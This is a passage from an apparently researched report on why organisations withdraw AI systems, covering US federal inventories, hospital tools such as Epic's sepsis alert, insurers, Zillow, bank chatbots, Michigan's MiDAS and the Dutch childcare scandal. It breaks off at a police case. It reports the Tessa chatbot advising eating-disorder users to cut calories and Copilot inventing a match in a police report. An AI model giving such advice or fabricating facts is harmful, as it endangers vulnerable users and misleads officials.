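The US federal government reported more than three times as many retirements in a year as Chappidi and Singh found worldwide in a decade, although many of the federal projects had probably never gone into use. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs alone retired 72 of the 227 uses on its 2024 list. Its active uses still rose from 130 to 138, so it was not cutting back on AI overall.

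The lists don't include the reasons agencies retired these systems. OMB's form has no field for the reason, and an agency can omit a retired use after listing it once. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department retired a score immigration officers had used since 2019 to estimate whether someone would abscond. An outside expert could only guess that it hadn't helped. The department also deleted the entry for a customer-service assistant without explanation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that agencies report inconsistently and some entries lack the identifiers needed to follow a system from year to year.

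A legal deadline did little to clarify why organisations stop using AI. US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum safeguards for their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that Veterans Affairs had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, while 90 stayed in use. The Department of Energy instead relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards.

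### What a count of withdrawals can't show

None of the three studies includes a count of comparable systems that stayed in use. Redden and colleagues found 32 cancellations in policing and law and one in health, but police forces may have had more systems or attracted more scrutiny. Their study also covered only government systems, so it would have missed a private hospital that dropped one. Half of the 32 cancellations were decisions to stop using facial recognition.

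The incident database doesn't give a withdrawal rate either. The 91 cases are 4.3% of its entries, but each entry is an incident rather than a deployed system, and some concern datasets or scams that no organisation could withdraw from service. Projects that organisations considered but never built are rarely recorded anywhere, even though the best decisions to do without AI may be among those unrecorded cases.

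The three totals can't be added together either, because the sources overlap. Johnson and colleagues also searched AIAAIC, and the predictive-policing software PredPol appears in both their study and Redden and colleagues' study. The data are also dated, since Redden and colleagues finished collecting cases in 2020 and Johnson and colleagues reviewed incidents only up to the end of 2023. An agency that dropped a model for poor accuracy in 2018 may have been right then, but today's models could do the same task far better.

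The studies are still useful for showing how systems fail and who forces organisations to stop using them. They also show that a system can stay in use when it isn't working, as robodebt did for years after its faults were known. But a hospital or a bank can't use them to estimate how likely its own AI system is to fail.

### Withdrawn systems often come back

Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent withdrawals because the system had stayed in use elsewhere or was later brought back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest.

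Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, count a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it. PredPol meets this definition, although other police forces kept using it. The company changed its name a month after Los Angeles police stopped using the software, and another firm acquired its technology in 2023. The same case can therefore count as a withdrawal in one study and be excluded from the other.

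Several practitioners in the survey expected their organisation to try again, for example when staff had more time. Chappidi and Singh recommend writing down the conditions for using a system again. A hospital that stops an alert system could require a new test on its own patients before turning it back on. Without such a condition, a new manager or a persuasive supplier may bring the system back without fixing the original fault.

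An AI system can keep affecting decisions after it is permanently withdrawn. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that old risk scores stay in the records, staff keep following routines designed around the software, and skills don't come back by themselves. The argument is mostly theoretical, and Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has independently documented how Amazon's hiring changed after it dropped a recruiting tool that penalised women. But it is plausible, especially for scores. If a caseworker sees in a file that the old system rated a family as high-risk, that score can anchor her judgment.

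In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation didn't reconsider decisions it had already made with the algorithm. British exam boards were an exception, replacing grades set by an algorithm with ones based on teachers' assessments.

### When AI was the wrong tool

To learn from a withdrawal, one has to ask what would justify using the system again.

| Why the organisation stopped | What would justify a return | Example |
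|---|---|---|
| Cost | More money or staff, or a cheaper product | Teams that bought a tool instead of building one |
| Scandal or lack of consent | Public consultation and a better process | Boston's school bus timetable |
| A fixable fault | A repair, and a test showing that it worked | A sepsis warning model that its supplier rebuilt |
| AI was the wrong tool | A change in the task, or in what people can check or undo | Software meant to predict criminality |

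Boston's schools used an algorithm to make bus pick-up times fairer across neighbourhoods, but they hadn't consulted parents. When parents protested about the disruption, officials dropped the plan and began working with them on new schedules. The failure was in consultation, so the case doesn't show that people plan bus routes better than software.

The developers of the criminality software couldn't measure what they wanted it to predict, so neither more computing power nor asking a person to make the same prediction would have helped. In such cases, it may be best to abandon the task. Johnson and colleagues point to another problem that greater accuracy wouldn't fix, since a surveillance system that identifies people more reliably may violate their rights more effectively.

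None of the three studies systematically compares error rates before and after an organisation returned to its conventional method, which would be the clearest evidence that AI was the wrong tool. Michigan, for example, went back to manual fraud checks after its software falsely accused thousands of people claiming unemployment benefits, and a 2017 law made manual checks compulsory. The law shows that lawmakers trusted human checkers more than the software, but it doesn't show how many false accusations human checkers make.

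Failed repairs are the next best evidence. Many owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues tried to fix their algorithm before giving it up. A withdrawal after several honest attempts suggests that the fault lay in the task or the method. But two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon halted a four-year pilot of software that screened reports of child maltreatment. Stopping may well have been right, but two weeks was too short to learn much about whether the software could be repaired or whether staff would decide better without it.

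## What have hospitals and health insurers withdrawn, and why?

Individual healthcare cases are more informative than the counts because they show what staff had to do with each output. Nebraska Medicine, a hospital group in Omaha, stopped a pilot of AI for its cancer registry even though the tool had apparently harmed nobody. Its accuracy had levelled off near 80%, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed*.

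A cancer registry is a database that researchers and health authorities use to track the disease. Trained registrars fill it by reading pathology reports and doctors' notes and entering facts such as the site, type and stage of each tumour.

### Why 80% accuracy can save no work

An AI that gets four records in five right saves little time if every record has to be right and nothing shows which ones are wrong. Suppose a registrar needs 30 minutes to complete a record by hand. With AI, she has to check every record and redo a fifth of them, which adds an average of 6 minutes per record, so she saves time only if a check takes less than 24 minutes. But she spends most of the 30 minutes finding the facts in the notes, and she has to find them again to check the AI's record. If a check takes 25 minutes, each record takes a minute longer on average with AI than by hand.

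It also matters whether the 80% refers to single entries or whole records. If the AI gets 80% of entries right, and errors in different entries are unrelated, only about 1% of 20-entry records will be free of mistakes. To get 80% of those records completely right, it would need to get almost 99% of entries right.

An accuracy of 80% would be enough if the AI could reliably identify the records it had got right, because registrars would then have to do only the rest. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs*, recommend dividing the work this way, based on four years of work at British Columbia's cancer registry. One of their tools checks whether a pathology report describes a tumour that the registry has to record, which is a narrower task than filling in a record.

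They illustrate the benefit with round numbers. The old system passes on 1,000 relevant reports and 400 irrelevant ones, and registrars spend a minute on each, or 1,400 minutes. The AI passes on the same 1,000 relevant reports but only 100 irrelevant ones, which cuts the reading to 1,100 minutes. It also highlights the sentences that led it to flag each report, which halves the time per report and brings the total down to 550 minutes. Nearly two-thirds of the saving therefore comes from faster checking, and the rest from better accuracy. However, registrars may skip the text that isn't highlighted, and they never see the reports that the AI discards. The registry's target was to miss fewer than 2% of relevant reports.

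AI has helped other registries too, so Nebraska's result is evidence against using one tool for one job, not against AI in registries generally. ORNL, an American government laboratory, says its software has greatly cut the time registries take to report cancers. Cancer Health describes a language model that matched or exceeded human accuracy on seven kinds of entry in a test on 100 records.

The pilot also involved the kind of work that Nebraska Medicine considers suitable for AI. In Alvarez & Marsal's *Building AI from Within at Nebraska Medicine* (2026), its digital chief, Michael Hasselberg, describes about 27 in-house tools for jobs such as insurance paperwork and managing beds. Nebraska Medicine avoids using AI for clinical decisions and direct contact with patients until people can better explain how generative models reach their outputs. Gamble reports in *Inside Job* that Hasselberg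 prefers back-office uses because staff can correct an error before it affects a patient. Staff could probably do that with the registry too, but the difficulty was how much checking this required.

Stopping probably wasted little work, too. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy*, the team can now build a prototype in days or weeks, whereas a language-processing model used to take six months to a year.

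### The sepsis alert that stayed in use

By contrast, independent tests found serious faults in the sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. Many hospitals kept the alert despite those findings.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculated every 15 minutes in later studies, and a high score triggers an alert. Conventionally, doctors and nurses watch for signs of infection and failing organs, sometimes using a simple score based on pulse, temperature and breathing.

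In the 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the 843, and only 183 hadn't received timely antibiotics. Staff therefore had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one patient whom they might otherwise have treated late.

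Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a broader definition of sepsis and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score.

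Other hospitals had similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model detected 14.7% of cases in two Houston emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. TechTarget describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, which found that the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits. To compare hospitals fairly, they set each hospital's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

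| Health system | AUROC | Patients with sepsis | Share of alerts that are right | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 4.0 |

The second version beat the first at every site. Only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were right. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon. When the second version caught a case, its alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. That lead time is an advantage if staff act on the alert.

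The table somewhat overstates the model's performance. Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the result of a basic blood test, because the model gives them no usable score. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching 42% overall. The table also counts one alert per visit, though a patient who stays a long time receives hundreds of scores. If staff responded to every high score, they would need 24 to 69 responses to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap, with an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by patient and 0.62 when judged score by score. Wong and colleagues suggest muting repeat alerts.

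Few hospitals seem to have gone back to working without an alert. All four health systems in the study, including Michigan, had used the first version for live alerts before they switched. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

Keeping a sepsis alert is defensible. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. That figure covers sepsis alerts in general, and hospitals often introduce an alert along with better training and faster treatment. The result supports having an alert but doesn't justify keeping the older of Epic's two models.

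The outcome in sepsis is usually clear within days, so any hospital could have found these faults in its own records. Many didn't look.

### A chatbot between a charity and its callers

The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, found out about a fault much faster. In March 2023 it told its helpline staff that the service would close, and it planned to direct people to a chatbot called Tessa. At the end of May, the activist Sharon Maxwell posted screenshots in which Tessa recommended counting calories and cutting 500 to 1,000 a day. This is ordinary weight-loss advice, but it can be dangerous for a person with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within about a day.

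Tessa had begun as fixed-rule software that gave answers written by experts, and researchers had tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women. The company that ran it later added generative AI, and the charity's leaders said they hadn't known. The trial therefore hadn't tested the version that gave the advice. Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers before users saw them, so the harm was caught only when a user knew enough to recognise it. Because the charity had closed its helpline, it had no AI-free service of its own to fall back on and could only refer people to other organisations.

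A helpline can use AI without replacing its staff. In December 2026, Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina decided to extend an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Unlike the charity's plan, Duke's keeps nurses behind the agent. But the figure measures workload, and to judge safety Duke would also need to know how many of the diverted callers should have reached a nurse straight away.

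### What technology chiefs have dropped

Most hospital withdrawals are less dramatic. In *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*, Becker's Hospital Review asked technology chiefs which AI tools they had stopped using.

| Health system | What it dropped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | A billing tool, before launch | Much harder to set up than the supplier had suggested |
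| Baptist Health South Florida | A guide that directed patients to the right kind of care | Fewer than 100 users a month, and too many referrals to urgent or emergency care |
| City of Hope, California | A commercial tool for improving clinical records | Data security and privacy |
| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots | Unproven in daily work, or likely to duplicate Epic's own tools |

Only the Florida guide had a fault in its medical advice. Nine times out of ten, it recommended urgent or emergency care to people who could have gone somewhere more suitable. That error is usually safer for the patient than the reverse, and a supplier that fears missing a heart attack has good reason to prefer it. But the patient may pay for a needless emergency visit and make others wait longer. Since so few people used the guide, the hospital might have dropped it even if its advice had been good.

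City of Hope's privacy concern was also serious, but it isn't a reason to do the task without AI, and City of Hope built its own AI tool instead. Duplication isn't a reason either. The South Carolina system MUSC Health, for example, dropped its plan to buy a small supplier's tool for handling insurers' denials because Epic had released its own. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which patients ignored some tools and Epic made others redundant. *Why some CIOs are reining in AI*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a small hospital that holds back on AI because it has too few staff to support many systems.

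We might learn more about safety from refusals to deploy AI than from tools that failed. Nebraska, for example, avoids using AI for clinical decisions. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026), leaders at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, among others, name uses they still reject. But Aaron Miri of Baptist Health in Jacksonville (a different organisation from the one in South Florida) says in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?* that his system was too cautious where it already had clear uses for AI.

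These interviews are with executives who agreed to talk to a trade magazine, and few executives would volunteer that a tool had injured someone. Better evidence may come from ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, which opened its error-reporting network to reports of AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports could reveal safety problems that a list of retired products leaves out.

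### Insurers and the refusals nobody appeals

Hospitals use AI to contest insurers' refusals, while insurers use it to help decide what to cover. Insurers' use of AI has led to lawsuits and complaints more often than to clear withdrawals.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides planning and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's rules. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

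The families also alleged that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 refusals lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. So at least 0.18% of the refusals were wrong, but nobody has tested the other 99,800. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably well below 90%, but the appeals don't allow a much more precise estimate.

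A high reversal rate also doesn't show that AI is worse than people. In 2018, the US health department's inspector general reported that patients or their doctors had appealed only about 1% of private Medicare plans' refusals between 2014 and 2016, and that the plans had overturned 75% of those. A fair comparison would have independent doctors review a random sample of refusals, some made with the tool and some without it. The doctors would have to work fast enough to help the patients, because a frail patient who goes home too early may fall or die before winning an appeal.

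Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people, has run a pilot called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds and some knee operations for arthritis. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. Doctors and members of Congress have complained that this rewards refusals and delays care, but the pilot continues.

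Its defenders point out that the treatments on the list are prone to fraud and overuse, and that an unnecessary operation can injure a patient and waste money. The pilot excludes emergency care, leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged, and requires a clinician to make any decision to refuse. This last safeguard is well aimed because a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health, whereas the harm from a wrong approval is mostly financial. It would be stronger if the clinician didn't work for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less.

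### What the cases have in common

| Case | How the fault came to light | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska's registry pilot | Accuracy stopped improving during the pilot | The registrars' usual work |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Researchers compared alerts with patients' records | A newer model at some hospitals, nothing at others |
| The Tessa chatbot | A user published its advice | Other organisations' services |
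| Florida's care guide | Low use and a pattern of needless referrals | Patients' usual routes to care |

The deciding problem in each case was how the tool fitted the work around it, so a test score alone would have been a poor guide. Even Nebraska's 80% figure led to withdrawal only because checking took so much work. The cases differ more in how the faults affected people while they lasted. Nebraska's registrars could correct a bad entry, but someone who followed Tessa's advice might already have become more ill by the time the charity acted.

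None of these decisions rests on a comparison of results with and without AI, like the one in the Swedish mammography trial. Nebraska's evidence comes closest to showing that people do the job better, but for a task in which an error rarely threatens a patient directly. Insurance refusals, by contrast, can do lasting harm, and hardly anyone checks the ones that patients accept, so an insurer could use a bad tool for years without learning that it should stop.

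## What have banks and other financial bodies withdrawn, and why?

A company that loses its own money through bad software usually finds out sooner than an insurer whose patients don't appeal. Zillow, an American property website, found out within months that it was paying too much for houses, but by then it owned thousands that it had overpaid for. In 2018 it had launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff, because house prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had expected.

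### How Zillow's errors piled up

Zillow had long published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's current value. A Zestimate that is 5% too high misleads the owner a little. Zillow Offers had the harder task of predicting a home's price three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021), and it risked the price of a house on each prediction.

Zillow (2021) told investors on a call that it had planned to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Its result swung from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. The gain was also a forecasting error, almost three times what the plan allowed, but it was easy to mistake for success because it made money.

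Zillow could confirm that it had overpaid for a house only by reselling it. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). At about 105 purchases a day, with four months between purchase and resale, a fault in the model could affect about 12,600 purchases before the first resale. Investors suing the company say it overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to write off up to $569 million, or about $31,600 per home. Write-offs in the last quarter were smaller than Zillow had expected, but its homes division still lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to its annual results.

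Owners could also choose which of the model's errors to accept. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so the model is right on average. If 15% of the owners who get high offers accept, and 5% of those who get low offers do, three-quarters of the houses bought are overpriced. The buyer then overpays by 2.5% on average, which alone would exceed Zillow's margin of two points. The acceptance rates are invented, though Zillow did say that only about a tenth of serious sellers took its offers. Testing the model on all homes would miss this problem, because the losses depend on its errors for the homes whose owners accept.

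The model may not have been the only problem. Zillow at first combined its algorithm with the judgment of pricing analysts. In February 2021 it began making initial offers in some markets without a pricing expert, according to a summary of the complaint by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022). The investors also allege that managers trying to catch up with competitors raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter, according to a court order in papers filed by Zillow (2026). According to the order, Zillow also cut what it paid for renovations, so many contractors turned the work down and houses took longer to sell.

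In one batch that Zillow planned to sell, the average house was priced at about $400,000. The maximum addition of 7% would be $28,000 on such a house, nearly as much as the average write-off. Managers presumably didn't add the maximum to every offer, so this doesn't show that their additions caused most of the loss. But the case is still weaker evidence against the algorithm than it first appears. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

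Zillow stopped using the model to buy homes with its own capital and went back to helping owners sell to other buyers, a business that doesn't depend on knowing the price in six months. It didn't return the forecasting to people, who might have been just as wrong about a market disrupted by the pandemic. It kept the Zestimate, a related model whose errors cost much less.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

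Unlike Zillow, which had months to notice its fault, the trading firm Knight Capital had only minutes to notice the faulty software that nearly bankrupted it in 2012. The software wasn't AI, and the cause was simple enough for investigators to trace line by line. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how it happened.

Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, so on 1 August the switch turned that function on in the missed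 server, which began sending orders without stopping.

The program produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault ran.

Knight's staff received 97 automatic emails that referred to the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the position passed it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the program in less than a second. It might also have occasionally interrupted legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several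 sources.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well. Going back to an earlier version is a common emergency plan for AI systems too, and it can fail in the same way if nobody has tested that version recently. The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the event. That check would have taken little time, whereas no reviewer could have kept up with the orders once they started.

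### Two chatbots and the staff they were meant to replace

Customer service has much lower stakes than setting a drug dose or detaining a suspect. A wrong answer about a refund is annoying, but the company can usually correct it. The reversals at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Klarna are therefore poor evidence about whether AI should be used for those higher-stakes tasks. They are more useful as examples of how companies misjudge what AI has saved them.

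In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank told its staff union that it would cut 90 jobs. It linked 45 of them to a new voice bot on its telephone line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers offered overtime and told team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and let the 45 workers keep their jobs. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

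The increase in calls doesn't prove that the bot failed, since calls might have risen even more without it. The expected reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also too small to see in the total. Tarre (2026) reports in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that the bank gets about 50,000 calls a day, so the reduction would be less than 1% of weekly calls. An interest-rate change or a fault in the bank's app could easily have hidden a difference of that size. The reduction also comes to only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people, which seems too few to make all their jobs unnecessary unless the calls were very long.

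The bank could have measured the effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff and comparing how much staff time each group used, including repeat calls over the next fortnight. A general rise in calls would have affected both groups equally.

The bank reversed the job cuts but kept using AI. Tarre reports that by July 2026 a new system was handling more than two million conversations a month. It sends fraud disputes down a fixed path and transfers customers to a person if they seem vulnerable. The bank says that 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations in May were resolved without leaving the messaging channel, but such a count can include customers who gave up, unless the bank checks who phones later.

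Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had more reason to think its chatbot worked. In its first month, in early 2024, the bot handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the total, and Klarna said it could do the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. CX Dive reports that Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. But according to Fortune (2025), the recruits were freelancers, and the company kept its policy of not replacing employees who left.

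The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was saying that it did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's "return to humans" therefore changed the part of the work that AI handled badly. Under the rule from the second section, the company had counted the lower handling cost but not the loss from poor answers.

Klarna's accounts don't show whether its new mix of chatbot and human agents is cheaper. The company spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). This spending fell from about 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%, but rose about 5% per active customer. It also includes work unrelated to the chatbot. A fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality, and Klarna reported a 25% drop in May 2025, around the time it admitted that quality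 had suffered. Perhaps the chatbot answered simple questions well enough to reduce repeat inquiries overall, while people with harder problems got worse service.

### False accusations in Michigan and the Netherlands

An accusation of fraud is far more serious than a poor answer in a chat. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraudulent benefit claims. It used fixed rules, so it wasn't AI in the sense used here. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't reply in time, or gave an answer the rules treated as suspicious, she could be found guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. MiDAS also sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over several months, so she seemed to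 have been paid in weeks when she had no job.

The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. The error rate was 44% in about 31,000 other cases where staff had played some part. These rates imply roughly 34,600 false findings, and most accounts put the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. Those accused faced penalties of up to four times the disputed benefit, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

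The lower error rate with staff involved suggests that human review helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. A rate of 44% is still terrible, and we can infer little from it about how staff would have done without MiDAS, because the same software had selected the cases and supplied the evidence. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years, but the state didn't agree to a $20 million settlement with people who had sued until 2022.

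The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit and pursued those it suspected of cheating. From 2013 it used an AI model trained on past cases to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and an official then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It also describes how officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had no way to judge whether the score made sense.

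The worst harm came afterwards. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature or part of a contribution, could lose the whole year's benefit and have to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority also refused many parents a repayment plan because it had labelled them as deliberate offenders. Officials, not the model, applied these rules, and the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until 2019. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the state now recognises many more victims than that. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and parents were still waiting for full compensation years later.

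The Dutch model has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%, because it selected people to investigate and didn't decide who was guilty. Some of the affected parents also came under suspicion without any score, through investigations of whole childcare agencies. Removing AI from one step helps little when the next step punishes honest mistakes as fraud. If the authority had picked families at random instead of using the model, foreigners would have faced less suspicion, but a missing signature would still have ruined any family that an official checked.

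### Why card-fraud screening lasts

Banks have used software that learns from data to look for stolen cards since the 1990s, and few people want them to stop. The software has a fraction of a second to compare each payment with the customer's habits and with known frauds, often alongside fixed rules. Analysts could not check every payment that quickly, so the realistic alternative without AI is fixed rules alone, such as blocking any payment above a set amount from a new country.

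Fraud-screening software can be worthwhile even though its alerts aren't especially accurate. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. The software catches 300 of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 genuine payments, or about 1,000 in all, so only 23% of its alerts are right. If the average fraud is worth 150 euros, the alerts prevent losses of 45,000 euros, and the screening is worthwhile as long as a false alert costs the customer and the bank less than about 45 euros combined. For most people, a false alert means a text message and a minute's delay.

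| | Michigan | Dutch childcare benefit | Card screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Decided that a claimant had committed fraud | Chose applications for officials to check | Holds or declines a payment |
| Type of software | Fixed rules | A model that learned from past cases | Usually AI and fixed rules together |
| What a false flag could lead to | Repayment and a heavy penalty | Repayment of a year's benefit | A delayed or failed payment |
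| Usual time to correct it | Years | Years | Minutes or days |

The cardholder also knows whether she made the payment, so the bank can learn within minutes whether an alert was right by asking her. If the software misses a fraud, she will probably notice it on her statement and complain, so the bank learns about missed frauds as well as false alerts. A sudden rise in false alerts shows up the same day. Customers have little reason to hide a fraud from the bank, because US and EU law generally limits what they can lose when a thief uses their card.

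An appeal is easy because the alert isn't an accusation. The customer answers "yes, that was me" and tries again, whereas a claimant in Michigan had to prove her innocence to an agency that had already ruled against her.

The advantages depend on how the bank uses the alert. A traveller whose only card stops working at night may be stranded, and a shop may lose a sale without learning that the payment was genuine. The bank is also likely to notice fraud losses more readily than the time its customers lose, so it may set the software to decline too many payments. If the bank uses the same score to close an account or report someone to the police, a mistake is harder to correct. The customer may be unable to pay rent and can't fix the problem by replying to a text, and the bank may not be free to tell her why it acted. An alert that is right 23% of the time is good enough for delaying a payment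 but far too weak for closing an account without a proper investigation.

### What supervisors require when a system fails

Most financial rules relevant to a failed AI system apply to technology in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to have plans for keeping important services running and to test those plans at least once a year. If a firm relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical function, it also needs a tested plan for leaving that supplier, with alternatives already identified. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

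In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look erroneous. The firm has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify them every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the firm hadn't considered in its own review what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

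The EU's AI Act will add AI-specific duties. From December 2027, it will treat as high-risk most credit scoring of individuals and the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The second group would probably include a model like the Dutch one. An organisation that has reason to think such a system endangers people's health, safety or rights will have to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud. That exemption is reasonable when a bank holds a card payment, but harder to defend when it closes an account because of the same score.

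None of these rules generally requires a bank to be able to work without AI. A bank can meet the exit-plan requirement by planning to switch to a second AI supplier, whose model may well make some of the same mistakes as the first supplier's.

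## What have police forces withdrawn, and why?

A false statement in a police report can stand for weeks, because the people it concerns may never see it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a committee in Birmingham a report that mentioned a football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The match never took place. According to a member of the force, the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that searches the web.

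### One invented match and seven other errors

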